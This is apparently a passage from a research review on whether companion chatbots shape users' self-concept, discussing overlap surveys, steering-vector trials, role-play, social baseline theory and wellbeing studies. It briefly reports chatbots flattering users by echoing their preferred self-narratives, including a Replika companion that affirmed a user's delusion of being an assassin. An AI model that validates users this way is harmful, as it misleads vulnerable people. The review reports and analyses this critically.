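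Users can score this high without having a romantic relationship with their chatbot. About 65% of the intimate-bonded users called it a friend, partner, spouse or sibling, but most of the others saw it as something like an adviser or therapist. Almost no one in this group called it an assistant or collaborator, compared with 28% of the objectified-utilitarian users.

The users who felt closest to their chatbot were also the most strongly motivated by what it could do for them. Sahandi and Banks infer that practical use and intimacy work together. This is consistent with the Arons' theory, in which a partner's resources are among the things a person takes into the self.

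In an earlier analysis of the same answers, Banks also found that companionship and usefulness tended to rise together. But after accounting for that tendency, she found a second pattern, in which people who were less interested in usefulness felt more overlap and more often thought the chatbot had feelings. She found a similar pattern among the additional 249 people, although she warns that overlap's role in it may be unstable. So some users may feel close to a chatbot largely because it is useful, and others despite not caring much about its usefulness. An analysis that places everyone on a single scale can easily hide that difference.

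### Can users feel overlap without seeing a mind?

Average mind perception stayed below 4, the midpoint of the scale, in every profile, so Sahandi and Banks conclude that users need not perceive a mind in a chatbot. Similarly, the participants Manoli and colleagues interviewed formed deep attachments to chatbots while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. The researchers call this combination bounded personhood.

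But the intimate-bonded users' average of 3.94 is almost exactly neutral, which suggests that they were unsure or disagreed with one another. Some of them may well have thought that their chatbot had feelings. The objectified-utilitarian users, who averaged 1.13, were much surer that theirs did not. So mind perception tended to rise with overlap, though not at every step. Sahandi and Banks have good evidence that people can feel close to a chatbot without firmly believing that it feels anything, but they have not shown that the belief makes no difference to how close people feel.

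Their analysis also did not cover agency, which the original survey had measured. In the main sample, people who scored higher on either part of Banks's scale attributed more agency to the chatbot.

### Is this a continuum of self-expansion?

Sahandi and Banks interpret the five profiles as points on a continuum of self-expansion, but the study did not test this interpretation. It used the IOS scale as one of the five measures to form the profiles, so differences in IOS scores between profiles are expected and are not a separate finding.

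The number of profiles was also partly a matter of judgement. One common measure of fit supported six profiles and another supported nine. Sahandi and Banks kept five because the sixth only split existing groups and added no distinct pattern. That choice is reasonable, but it means the boundaries between the profiles should not carry much weight.

A simpler account of the continuum is that some people like their chatbots more than others do. Someone who is delighted with a chatbot will probably rate everything about the connection higher, including how inspiring, useful and close it is, than someone who is bored with it. Enthusiasm can't fully explain the profiles, because the neutral-utilitarian users felt less close to their chatbots than the intimate-casual users did but saw slightly more feeling in them. Still, it would produce much the same order from the bottom profile to the top.

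Researchers would need to measure something that only self-expansion predicts to distinguish it from enthusiasm, such as the changes in self-description that the Arons found in students who fell in love. The closest item in Banks's scale is the statement that the connection "makes me better", which people might endorse because they had learned to cook or slept better.

Relatedness and loneliness are more informative in one respect, because neither was used to form the profiles. A user's profile accounted for 34% of the variation in relatedness but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Part of the link with relatedness, however, arises because the questions overlap. People who had already agreed that their connection with the chatbot involved mutual care and a strong bond were likely to say that talking to it made them feel close and cared for.

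The loneliness questions covered feeling left out, feeling isolated and lacking companionship in general, so they are a better check on whether the relationship matters outside the chat. The intimate-bonded users were the least lonely, which doesn't fit the picture of the isolated Replika user. But only three of the ten comparisons between pairs of profiles were statistically significant. Even if the difference is real, a one-time survey can't show whether closeness to a chatbot eases loneliness or whether less lonely people grow close to one more easily.

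Relatively few participants named a companion on a dedicated app, so the sample also can't show whether companion apps produce more overlap than general assistants. Banks compared the types of product on her own scale and found no difference in connective coordination. Eudaimonic exchange was slightly higher for general-purpose models than for companion apps in the main sample, but not in the second. Users of companion apps did not report a stronger bond, although one would expect them to if the product alone explained why Replika ranked above a close friend and ChatGPT below every human relationship. This suggests that what people want from a chatbot matters at least as much as which one they use.

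### Self-AI integration

In 2024, Alabed and colleagues proposed another way of sorting users in the *European Journal of Marketing*. As Sahandi and Banks summarise it, their typology has four kinds of relationship with conversational AI: functional, aspiring, committed and replacement. It classifies relationships by self-congruence, which is how well the AI matches the user's view of himself, and self-AI integration, which is how far the AI has become part of the self.

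Myers's results for best friends suggest that it is sensible to distinguish a chatbot's similarity to its user from its importance to him. A chatbot could resemble its user without mattering much to him, or matter a great deal to a user who finds it nothing like himself. Researchers who asked only about similarity in a survey could mistake the first user for someone who has made the chatbot part of himself.

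A typology that classifies relationships by integration assumes that integration occurs. It can help researchers describe how users differ, but they can't use it to check whether a user who seems highly integrated has a changed self-concept or just a strong attachment.

The same caution applies to *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction published between 2013 and 2025. It uses the overlapping circles in a framework called the Inclusion of AI-Self, which runs from "separated" to "merged". The circles classify how researchers have described relations between AI and the self, not how users scored their own, so the "merged" end is not evidence that any user has reached it.

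### The missing reaction-time and memory tests

None of these studies gave companion users the me/not-me task or the memory test for confusion between self and other. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that had used the me/not-me task with them, although a psychology journal may have published one. The evidence described here is therefore about how close users feel to their chatbots. So far, researchers can only infer from studies of couples and friends whether users also confuse a chatbot's traits with their own.

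The inference is riskier for chatbots than for human relationships. Even among people, the link between the circles and slowed reaction times is weak, and it may depend on years of shared life that a user hasn't had with a chatbot. But a user may exchange more words with a chatbot in a week than with most friends in a month, and nobody knows whether shared years or the amount of conversation matters more.

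Running the me/not-me task with companion users would be fairly easy, but researchers would need to choose the participants and the comparison carefully. Replika sells options for customising a companion's personality. If a user has designed his companion to resemble himself, researchers would have few differing traits to test, and he would already share many traits with it before the relationship could have changed him.

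A timid user who asked for a bold companion would be a more useful participant. Researchers could test her in the first week and again some months later, comparing her answers about the companion with her answers about another chatbot whose personality she knows but which she never talks to. If she hesitated longer over the word "bold" in the later test, that would be hard to explain by similarity between her and the companion.

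## How conversation with a chatbot can change a user's self-concept

A timid woman who talks to a bold companion chatbot for some months could come to think of herself as bold in several ways. She might confide in the chatbot and pick up some of its manner from the replies. She might rehearse difficult conversations with it and get better at them. She might believe it when it calls something she did brave. Or she might write a bold character because she already wants to be bold, and then find that she can play the part herself. These routes lead to somewhat different changes, and the evidence for some is much thinner than for others.

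### Confiding in a chatbot

The route most like human friendship begins when a user tells a chatbot something personal and gets an attentive reply. The user has to think about himself to keep the conversation going, and the replies give him an impression of the chatbot's personality, such as cheerful or calm. If chatbots affect people as human conversation partners do, he should feel closer to the chatbot, and his view of himself should move a little toward its traits. Earlier research found this convergence among groups of friends, and even between two people after a single conversation.

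Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, tested whether talking with a chatbot can change how people see their own personality. They had 92 American adults rate themselves on 20 traits from 0 to 100, chat with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes, and then rate themselves again. Half the participants, chosen at random, discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The others discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. The researchers also had GPT-4o complete the same scale 100 times and averaged its answers to get its personality profile.

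Among the 46 people who discussed personal topics, the average gap between their own ratings and GPT-4o's shrank from about 21 points per trait to about 19. In the other group it shrank by less than half as much, and that change wasn't statistically significant. The people who discussed personal topics also became slightly more similar to one another, as they would if they were all moving toward the same model. Thirty-three of them said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

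This is the most direct evidence that talking to a chatbot can shift a person's self-concept, but the shift was small. Across the whole sample, ratings changed by about 8 points per trait between the two sittings, and movement toward GPT-4o accounted for only a small part of that change.

A bigger problem is that everyone talked to the same model with its default personality. Twelve of the 20 traits were positive and eight were negative, and a model trained to be pleasant probably scores well on most of them. Participants who described their hopes to an encouraging chatbot might feel better about themselves in general, and their ratings would then move toward GPT-4o's even if its particular personality had no effect on them. The impersonal group doesn't rule this out, because a chat about cats gives people less reason to feel good about themselves. A better test would give some participants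 a gloomy or brusque chatbot and measure whether they then rated themselves as gloomier or brusquer. Li and colleagues recommend varying the personality in future work.

They also measured self-concept only once after the conversation, as soon as it ended, and describe the change as a short-term shift. It could have disappeared by the next morning. They cite studies of human conversation in which such shifts carried over to later occasions, but a companion user's self-concept might just as easily move toward the chatbot each evening and back again each day.

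### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer and controlled how the chatbot behaved. In a randomised trial, they asked 2,028 British adults to talk with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some participants got a relationship-seeking model, which was warm and sociable in ways that invite a bond, while others got a relationship-avoiding model, which was cold and formal.

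The researchers produced these differences with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it generated a reply. They trained the vector on thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and the other relationship-avoiding. Adding the vector made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

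The dose is the number by which the researchers multiplied the vector. At 0, the model (Llama 3.1 70B) behaved as it normally would. At +1, it joked, expressed emotions and talked as though it had experiences, and at −1 it was most impersonal. Each participant was assigned one of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. Before the trial, 297 other people had rated conversations at various doses, and they found the model more relationship-seeking at higher doses. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like theirs at a dose of about +0.3.

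They also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and the rest to debate British policy. In a separate random assignment, half had a model that could draw on summaries of their earlier conversations.

Each week, participants rated their attachment to the model on scales from 0 to 100. Those with relationship-seeking models scored 10 points higher than those with relationship-avoiding models on feeling understood and connected, and 6 points higher on sadness that the week's conversations were over. They also scored 2 to 3 points higher on reliance on the model and on comfort sharing personal thoughts. Attachment peaked at a dose of +0.5 rather than +1, so beyond a certain point more warmth seems to reduce attachment.

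Increasing enjoyment of the conversations does not explain why attachment grew. In the first session, relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the difference had fallen to 4 points. Over the same month, participants became sadder at the end of each week's conversations, especially with relationship-seeking models. When the trial ended, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model.

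After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models in participants' emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The relationship-seeking models improved people's mood by about 2.5 points right after a conversation, but this effect faded over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

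The trial was not designed to measure self-concept. Participants completed the IOS scale every week, but the main analyses cover their feelings about the model, their attachment to it and their wellbeing. The trial is evidence that a warmer manner makes people feel more understood and slightly more willing to confide, which is the first half of the route. It does not show whether confiding then changes how they see themselves.

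One result also fits poorly with the idea that users take a companion into the self because it seems to know them increasingly well. People who discussed emotional topics were more comfortable confiding than people who debated policy, and the difference grew from about 4 points in the first week to 9 in the last. But people in every condition felt less understood as the month went on. If the idea were right, both comfort with confiding and feeling understood should have risen.

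### Learning something with a chatbot

A user's self-concept can also change through learning. He asks for help with something he finds hard, uses the advice, and gradually comes to think of himself as someone who can do it. The expected change is a new ability or role, which need not resemble the chatbot's personality.

*From Content to Strategy* (2026) describes people who used AI to handle difficulties in their relationships. One man said he had absorbed the new ways of communicating it taught him and could now manage similar situations on his own, so he had apparently learned a skill. A woman felt that she communicated poorly but sounded good with AI's help, and asked, "is that really me?" She still needed the chatbot, but she knew it, which puts her in a better position than the third version of Anders, who believed that Juno's letters showed his own talent. A researcher could tell the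 three apart by asking them to predict how well they would do without the chatbot and then having them try.

The same study suggests how these changes might spread. One participant sometimes felt that her partner was dating the AI instead of her. When someone borrows a manner from a chatbot, a partner's or friend's responses may confirm it as part of who that person is or, as in this participant's case, make the person doubt that it is. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue more generally in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that habits people form with language models spread into their interactions with one another.

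Learning from a chatbot gives the least reason, of all the ways it can change a user's self-concept, to think that the chatbot itself has become part of the user, because a user who learns tact from a chatbot could have learned it from a book.

### Accepting a chatbot's account of events

People also form their self-concepts by telling stories about what has happened to them, and listeners help shape those stories. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, gives the example of telling Claude about an uncomfortable conversation at work. If Claude replies that she was brave to have it, she may adopt an interpretation she would not have reached alone. If this happened often enough, she might come to think of herself as brave.

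The trait she acquires in this way isn't copied from the chatbot, so she could learn to think of herself as brave from a chatbot that seems timid. Researchers who compare users' traits with the chatbot's, as Li and colleagues did, would therefore miss this kind of change or mistake it for something else.

Osler sees two opposite dangers. One is narrative deference, in which a person lets someone else decide what an important experience in their life meant. Users may be especially prone to this with a chatbot because it converses like a person but seems as impartial as a machine. The other danger is that users have too much control over the story. If Osler described herself as quiet, her sister would doubt it, but a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may go along with it. By choosing what to tell the chatbot and how to ask, users can get it to repeat the story they prefer, which then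 looks independently confirmed. Osler supports these philosophical arguments with examples, not measurements of how often either danger occurs.

A chatbot's interpretation of a user can also outlast the conversation that produced it. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a chatbot called Day that used written profiles of its users to guide how it talked to each of them. One profile described a person who "often downplays personal struggles" and whose wish to be good and caring sometimes led to self-sacrifice. If a chatbot treats someone as self-sacrificing in every conversation, that person may start to remember the occasions that fit the description.

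*Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev et al., 2026) examines how people react when AI reinterprets their experiences in their own voice. Twenty-eight people, nearly all graduate students, wrote about something stressful, and GPT-4o rewrote each account in the first person to make it more constructive. Participants rated both versions from 1 to 5 on how well the text reflected who they were, how well it reflected who they wanted to be, and how much it felt like their own.

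On average, the rewritten version scored 1.29 points lower on reflecting who participants were and 0.61 points higher on reflecting who they wanted to be. Ownership fell most, by 1.93 points, but people would probably feel less ownership of their writing after anyone rewrote it, and the study had no human editor for comparison.

In interviews, participants understood the AI in three ways. Some saw it as a mirror that reflected their own thoughts, often in better order. Some saw it as another self, a more positive version of them that could be inspiring or intrusive. One participant wanted to ask it, "Why are you trying to be me?" Others saw it as a social actor, an outsider whose advice they judged as they would a friend's or a stranger's. Yang and colleagues suggest that people saw a mirror when the AI's text was close to their existing view of themselves, another self when it partly matched,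 and an outsider when it matched little.

If that is right, people most readily accept as their own the interpretations that change them least. But an interpretation that mostly reflects what a person already thinks can still add something. One woman had never thought of a past relationship as "beneficial" until the model used the word, and she said it helped her reflect. This was a single session with a writing tool, not a companion chatbot. The ratings were of the texts and don't show whether anyone's view of themselves had changed a week later.

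### Writing the companion's character

The last route is role-play. Before the conversation begins, a user writes a character for the companion, and often one for himself, and then acts out a relationship between them. When the companion treats him as the person he is pretending to be, he can find out whether the role suits him. People did this long before chatbots. *AI-Mediated Self* recounts how players of early text-based online games used them to try out different identities.

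*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the practice. It concerns Character.AI, an app on which people create characters and chat with their own or other people's. The researchers collected 22,374 posts from the app's Reddit forum, developed themes by reading several hundred of them, and used a language model to sort the rest. They describe users as both performers and directors. As performers, users act as themselves, as improved versions of themselves, or as someone else, such as a dragon or a ghost. As directors, they write the companion's character and correct the companion when it breaks character.

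Some of this role-play clearly affected how users saw themselves. One user who was already questioning his gender tried he/him pronouns with the chatbots "to see how it felt", found it amazing, and credited the app with helping him realise that he was trans. But many users distinguish themselves from the characters they play. A lesbian user who sometimes played out romances with male characters explained, "I'm not my character and it's fun!" Others avoided giving a persona their real name so that they could deny the chats were theirs if anyone found them.

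Ma and colleagues use "identity" interchangeably with "character" or "persona", so when they write that users and chatbots construct identities together, they do not mean that users' self-concepts have changed. About 5% of the posts concerned users playing a persona, but this measures how often people on the forum discuss it, not how many users it changes. People who discovered something important about themselves may also be more likely to post than people who played a persona briefly and forgot about it.

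Users don't have complete control over the companion either. One user made a character shorter than herself, but it still claimed to tower over her. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a woman from a family that favoured boys wanted to know how it felt to be the favourite. She played a spoiled son and asked the chatbot to play a mother who neglected her daughters, but the mother stayed fair and kind to everyone. The scene didn't reproduce her family, but it contained something she had not written. Users can take in something new from a companion only if it adds to what they put there.

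### Projection or inclusion?

The hardest problem in interpreting any evidence of overlap is that a user may feel that a chatbot is part of him because he has projected his own traits and opinions onto its replies, without taking in anything new. He would honestly choose heavily overlapping circles on the IOS scale. Myers's participants tended to choose more overlapping circles when they felt more similar to their best friend, and a chatbot can easily make a user feel that it is like him.

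The extreme case is a chatbot designed to copy its user. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) reports on "self-clones" built to give mental health support. Many participants said the clone's advice was close to what they would have done anyway, and this made them more receptive to it. One said, "I do give the best advice after all!" That user might well report complete overlap with the clone, but the overlap would show only that the clone was a good copy.

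Ordinary chatbots may invite projection too. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants used models with no memory of earlier conversations. They still rated the relationship-seeking models as more personalised than the relationship-avoiding ones, by 13 points out of 100, a difference that stored information about them could not explain. Li and colleagues worry that participants in their own experiment may have used themselves as the starting point when rating the chatbot's personality, because they had rated their own on the same scale shortly before. As a group they described GPT-4o accurately, but individuals could still have seen it as more like themselves than it was.

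Projection can have serious consequences even when it adds no new trait to the user's self-concept. Osler discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who was arrested in 2021 over a plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II and was later diagnosed with psychosis. He already believed that he was a trained assassin, and his Replika companion helped him keep that belief by telling him that he was right.

A third possibility is that the chatbot has actually become more like the user, because language models adapt to the style of whoever is talking to them. Suppose Anders rates himself 2 out of 7 for playfulness and his chatbot, Juno, 6. A year later, the gap between the ratings has halved. The invented figures below show three ways this could have happened. The last column shows how outside readers who have seen Juno's messages but don't know Anders rate Juno.

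| | Anders rates himself | Anders rates Juno | Outside readers rate Juno |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| A year later, if he projected | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A year later, if Juno adapted to him | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A year later, if he changed | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Anders would give the same answer in all three cases if a survey asked him only how similar he and Juno were. The surveys of companion users had no outside readers, so their results can't distinguish these cases either.

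Even the last row doesn't prove that Anders took playfulness from Juno. He is a widower, and he may have become more playful as his grief eased. Or he may have chosen a playful companion because he already hoped to become more playful. In that case the change is real, but it came from his own wishes, and Juno only gave him somewhere to practise.

Researchers would need to choose the companion's traits themselves to separate inclusion from all of these. They could randomly assign similar users to a playful or a solemn companion and have outside readers check that each companion stayed playful or solemn. If users absorbed the companion's traits, those with the playful one would come to describe themselves as more playful than those with the solemn one, and the difference would remain some days after their last conversation. If users were only projecting, their self-descriptions would not depend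 on which companion they got, and their descriptions of the companion would drift toward their initial self-descriptions.

Researchers could also give users the me/not-me task several times during the study to check whether they have begun to confuse the companion's traits with their own.

The main technical difficulty is keeping the companion from adapting to its user, and Kirk and colleagues have largely solved it. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner partway through a conversation, models that relied on written instructions dropped by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point. Steering could in principle keep a companion equally playful for a month, regardless of what its user wanted.

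## Whether a chatbot can share the load as a close person does

A user can also include a chatbot in the self by counting its help among his own resources, without taking on any of its traits. According to social baseline theory, people do this with those close to them, and it saves them effort and worry. A companion chatbot can give advice and comfort, but it cannot hold the user's hand, fetch a doctor or share the danger. Whether it lightens a user's load therefore depends on which parts of a close person's help matter most.

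### What the theory claims

Lane Beckes and James Coan set out the theory in their 2011 paper *Social Baseline Theory*. They treat company as the normal state, whereas psychologists often study people alone and treat support as something added. Gross and Medina-DeVilliers compare this baseline to body temperature. Someone who is alone has to be more watchful, just as someone who gets cold has to shiver.

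The two views predict different activity in the brain regions that regulate emotion. If support is an extra that people use to control their fear, these regions should work harder when support is present. If support is the baseline, they should work less, because there is less fear to control.

A woman hiking with strangers can share the risk of snakes with them. If her husband comes too and reads maps well, she can also share the work of finding the route. Sharing work also has drawbacks. Gross and Medina-DeVilliers describe memory experiments in which groups recalled more than individuals, but less than the same people did when they worked separately and the researchers pooled their answers. The loss was smaller among friends.

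Relying on someone is also risky. If a man stops keeping watch because he thinks his friend is doing it, but the friend has fallen asleep, he is in more danger than before. Gross and Medina-DeVilliers suggest that the brain in effect bets on how reliable other people are, based on past experience with them.

Coan and Sbarra link the theory to the self-concept in a 2015 paper, also called *Social Baseline Theory*. They propose that the brain achieves these savings partly by incorporating partners into its representation of the self. On this account, a person whose relationship ends has to redefine himself as independent, and faces more risk and effort as a result. This claim could be wrong even if the rest of the theory is right. A good lock, for example, helps a householder sleep better without becoming part of how his brain represents him.

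### The hand-holding experiments

The best-known test of the theory, *Lending a Hand* (Coan, Schaefer and Davidson, 2006), scanned the brains of only 16 married women as they faced possible electric shocks. A red X on a screen meant a one-in-five chance of a shock to the ankle, and a blue O meant no shock. After each signal, the woman waited 4 to 10 seconds for the outcome. She saw 24 signals while holding her husband's hand, 24 while holding the hand of a male experimenter she had not met and could not see, and 24 while holding no one's hand.

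The researchers identified 24 brain regions that were more active after an X than after an O when the women held no hand. In eight of these regions, the response to threat depended on whose hand they held. Compared with no hand, a husband's hand lowered the response in seven regions and a stranger's hand lowered it in five. The eighth region, which is involved in regulating emotion, responded less with the husband than with the stranger. The women also found the experience less unpleasant with their husband than with the stranger or alone.

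In three other regions, women who rated their marriage more highly had weaker responses to threat, but only while holding their husband's hand. With only 16 participants, correlations like these are very uncertain, and two of the three were not statistically significant on their own. The study also excluded couples who were dissatisfied with their marriage.

A larger study supported part of the result. *Relationship status and perceived support in the social regulation of neural responses* (Coan, Beckes and colleagues, 2017) tested 110 people who came with a spouse, a partner they lived with or were dating, or a friend. Holding that person's hand reduced distress and brain activity related to vigilance and self-control, with no detectable difference between spouses and friends. A stranger's hand had no effect, so the benefit may depend on knowing the person, at least in a scanner.

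A later experiment gives reason to doubt how reliable the hand-holding effect is. In *Mechanisms supporting the social regulation of neural threat responding with marital partners*, Beckes, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021) tested whether hand-holding works through the body's own opioids by giving 60 married people either naltrexone, which blocks opioids, or a placebo. Holding a partner's hand reduced the response to threat in people who took naltrexone, which suggests that opioids aren't necessary. But it did not reduce the response in the placebo group, which was the closest thing to a repeat of the original experiment.

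Lower brain activity also doesn't always mean that someone is calmer. Maresh, Beckes and Coan (2013), in *The social regulation of threat-related attentional disengagement in highly anxious individuals*, found that very anxious people had less activity in several regions when they faced the shocks alone. The researchers took this as a sign that these people had turned their attention away from a threat they found overwhelming. In the main hand-holding studies, participants reported feeling better, which supports the simpler interpretation that lower activity meant they were calmer.

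A chatbot can't hold someone's hand, but touch may not be essential. Coan, Beckes and colleagues cite a study in which a parent's presence reduced anxious children's brain responses to mildly threatening words even without touch. They also cite studies in which photographs or other reminders of loved ones had similar effects. The person in a photograph does nothing at that moment, so any calming effect presumably comes from what they have done before and could do again.

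### Threat to a friend and threat to oneself

The evidence that the brain represents a close person as part of the self comes from a different experiment, in which Beckes, Coan and Hasselmo (2013, *Familiarity promotes the blurring of self and other*) scanned people while a threat was directed at them, at a friend or at a stranger. They tested whether the participants who responded most strongly to a threat to themselves also responded most strongly to a threat to the other person. Earlier studies of empathy had usually looked for brain regions that were active, on average, both when participants were in pain and when someone else was.

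Whether two sets of responses have the same average and whether they are correlated are different questions, as a made-up example shows. Suppose three participants have responses of 2, 4 and 6 when they are threatened themselves, and 5, 2 and 5 when a stranger is threatened. Both sets average 4, but they are uncorrelated. When a friend is threatened, the participants' responses are 1, 2 and 3. The average is only half as high, but these responses correlate perfectly with their responses to their own danger.

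Brain responses to a threat to oneself correlated with responses to a threat to a friend, but not to a stranger, in several regions, including the anterior insula, the putamen and the supramarginal gyrus. The researchers suggest that as people bond, the brain's representations of self and other increasingly overlap.

A simpler explanation is that some people are more fearful than others. A fearful person will probably react strongly to threats to himself and to anyone he cares about, while a shock to a stranger may not matter much to him. That would produce a correlation for friends and not for strangers, even if the brain represented the friend as a separate person. The experiment is good evidence that people respond differently to a friend's danger than to a stranger's, but weaker evidence that the friend has become part of the self.

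### What the theory predicts for a chatbot

A chatbot that only converses can do little to share physical risk. It won't notice smoke in the kitchen, so having it there gives a user no good reason to be less watchful. It can help with threats the user can describe or paste in, such as a landlord's letter that might be an eviction notice.

A chatbot can also share mental work. A user can plan a difficult week with it, ask what his sister might have meant, or calm down by talking to it after an argument. The theory predicts that these tasks will take him less effort when the chatbot is available. The benefit should also grow as he gets to know it, since *Social baseline theory* (2022), a later review by Beckes and Sbarra, describes the people who help as "familiar and predictable". A chatbot is more reliable than a friend in one respect, because it will answer at any hour.

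If a user's baseline has come to include the chatbot, he should also find things harder when it is unexpectedly unavailable than he did before he started using it. Someone who merely enjoys the conversations would miss them, but his other problems would not seem any bigger.

Whether a chatbot can share the load depends on whether people benefit from the help they actually have or the help they think they have. Coan, Beckes and colleagues note that many researchers think the support people believe is available is only loosely related to the support they receive, and may matter more for their health. Other researchers disagree. In one study of older people, being isolated had more effect on how long they lived than feeling lonely did.

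Someone could feel as safe with a chatbot as with another person and yet be much less safe. Suppose Anders, the widowed bookkeeper, feels so well looked after by his chatbot Juno that he stops seeing his neighbour. One night he has chest pains. Juno can tell him to call an ambulance, and that might save his life, but the neighbour would have come over, unlocked the door for the crew and gone with him to the hospital.

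People's beliefs about who they are talking to can also change how close they feel. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI created more closeness than people did in emotionally engaging conversations, but only when it was labelled as human. One explanation is that people care about what their conversation partner could do for them later. They may also value comfort more when they think someone has taken the trouble to give it.

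### Relief from loneliness

De Freitas summarises experiments, including his own, that test part of these predictions. Talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely straight afterwards. It helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to an assistant designed for tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It seemed to help mainly because people felt heard.

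These results show that a chatbot can provide comfort, but they compare it with a stranger, not a close friend. In the 2017 hand-holding study, holding a stranger's hand did not reduce the response to threat. A chatbot could therefore relieve loneliness as well as a stranger does and still be unable to share the load as a friend does.

Over a week of daily use, people got relief from each conversation, but it did not build up from day to day. If they had begun to count on the chatbot as they would on a friend, we might expect them to feel less alone between conversations too. A week may be too short for that, since friendships usually take longer. But in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants who used warmer models ended up no less lonely than those who used colder ones.

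In another trial, which De Freitas also describes, Li, Folk and colleagues had some participants text a supportive chatbot every day and others text a randomly chosen peer. Texting the peer reduced loneliness more. This fits the idea that a person offers resources a chatbot lacks. You might run into a peer at lunch, borrow her notes or meet her friends.

The comparison was not quite fair, however. Participants paired with a peer had met them briefly beforehand, and De Freitas points out that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, it was more like a new stranger each day. The trial shows that a supportive manner isn't enough to match a human peer, but it leaves open whether a chatbot with a good memory could.

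### Companionship and wellbeing on Character.AI

Experiments like these mostly give chatbots to people who were not already using them for company. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, provides the best evidence about people who chose to use one. It surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, 237 of whom also shared their chats.

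Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers measured wellbeing with six questions on loneliness, social support and belonging as well as mood and life satisfaction.

Users who mainly wanted companionship had lower wellbeing than other users. The difference (a coefficient of −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25) was about as large as the difference between single users and users in a relationship. Wellbeing was also lower among people who described their chatbot as a companion, and among those with a larger share of companionable conversations. Because all three measures gave similar results, the finding is unlikely to be an accident of how the researchers defined companionship.

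People who talked to chatbots mainly for companionship had especially low wellbeing if they used them intensively or were very willing to disclose personal things to them. These two results are less secure, because only about 130 people gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, and neither result was statistically significant when the researchers used people's descriptions of their chatbot instead of their stated main reason.

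The study reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) measured everyone only once, so it cannot show that chatbots make people lonelier, although the article presents it as evidence that they can. People who are already unhappy may look for a companion and tell it about their troubles, and the chats suggest that this happens. Among the most personal conversations, 61% were about emotional distress and 18% about suicidal thoughts. Most of this distress more plausibly led to the conversations than resulted from them.

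Offline friendships may also explain part of the difference. People who had fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to want companionship from a chatbot and had much lower wellbeing. When Zhang and colleagues took the number of confidants into account, the coefficient for companionship shrank from −0.48 to −0.22. Some of the drop may have occurred because that analysis also left out how intensively people used chatbots.

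Social baseline theory suggests that if a chatbot could stand in for a close person, having few confidants should matter less to people who use a chatbot for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this. They conclude from further tests that any such effect is too small to matter, but their confidence interval, from −0.14 to 0.28, seems wide enough to include a moderate effect.

Their results for intensive use in general are more ambiguous. Having more confidants was less strongly associated with wellbeing among people who used chatbots intensively. Zhang and colleagues see this as consistent with chatbots weakening the benefits of friendship, but it fits equally well with chatbots helping isolated people most. The same statistic also means that intensive use was more strongly associated with higher wellbeing among people with few confidants. The coefficient for intensive use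 is about 0.36 for people one standard deviation below the average number of confidants and 0.14 for those one standard deviation above it.

Both interpretations are uncertain because the intensity scale measured feelings toward chatbots as well as time spent with them, so people who are generally positive may have scored higher on both intensity and wellbeing. An experiment would be much more informative. Researchers could recruit people with few confidants, randomly give half of them a companion chatbot for several months, and see whether it improved their wellbeing and whether it led them to see their friends less.

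### Brain activity after talking to a virtual agent

Brain imaging might seem a more direct test of whether a chatbot has become part of someone. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Falling in love with AI virtual agents*, studied how female students in China respond to male virtual characters. In a first experiment with 117 students, the character played a caring former friend. Some students talked with a version run by a language model, while others only read its lines. The students felt the most romantic interest when the character was both good-looking and responsive.

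*Brain scans shed light on why women develop romantic feelings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a second experiment, with 42 students who had boyfriends. The researchers recorded the students' brain activity while they recalled memories of the characters and of their boyfriends. The more interactive characters produced more activity in several regions and less in the supramarginal gyrus, which helps people tell their own emotions from other people's. Hedrih reports that the researchers suspect the students had projected their feelings onto the character, blurring the boundary between self and machine.

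That is a guess about what the brain activity means, not something the experiment measured. A brain region can do several things, so lower activity doesn't show which of them changed. In the hand-holding studies, activity in the supramarginal gyrus also fell when wives held the hand of either their husband or a stranger, and Coan, Schaefer and Davidson connected that region with the body's physical reaction to threat. It would be implausible to conclude from the drop that the wives had confused themselves with a stranger they couldn't see.

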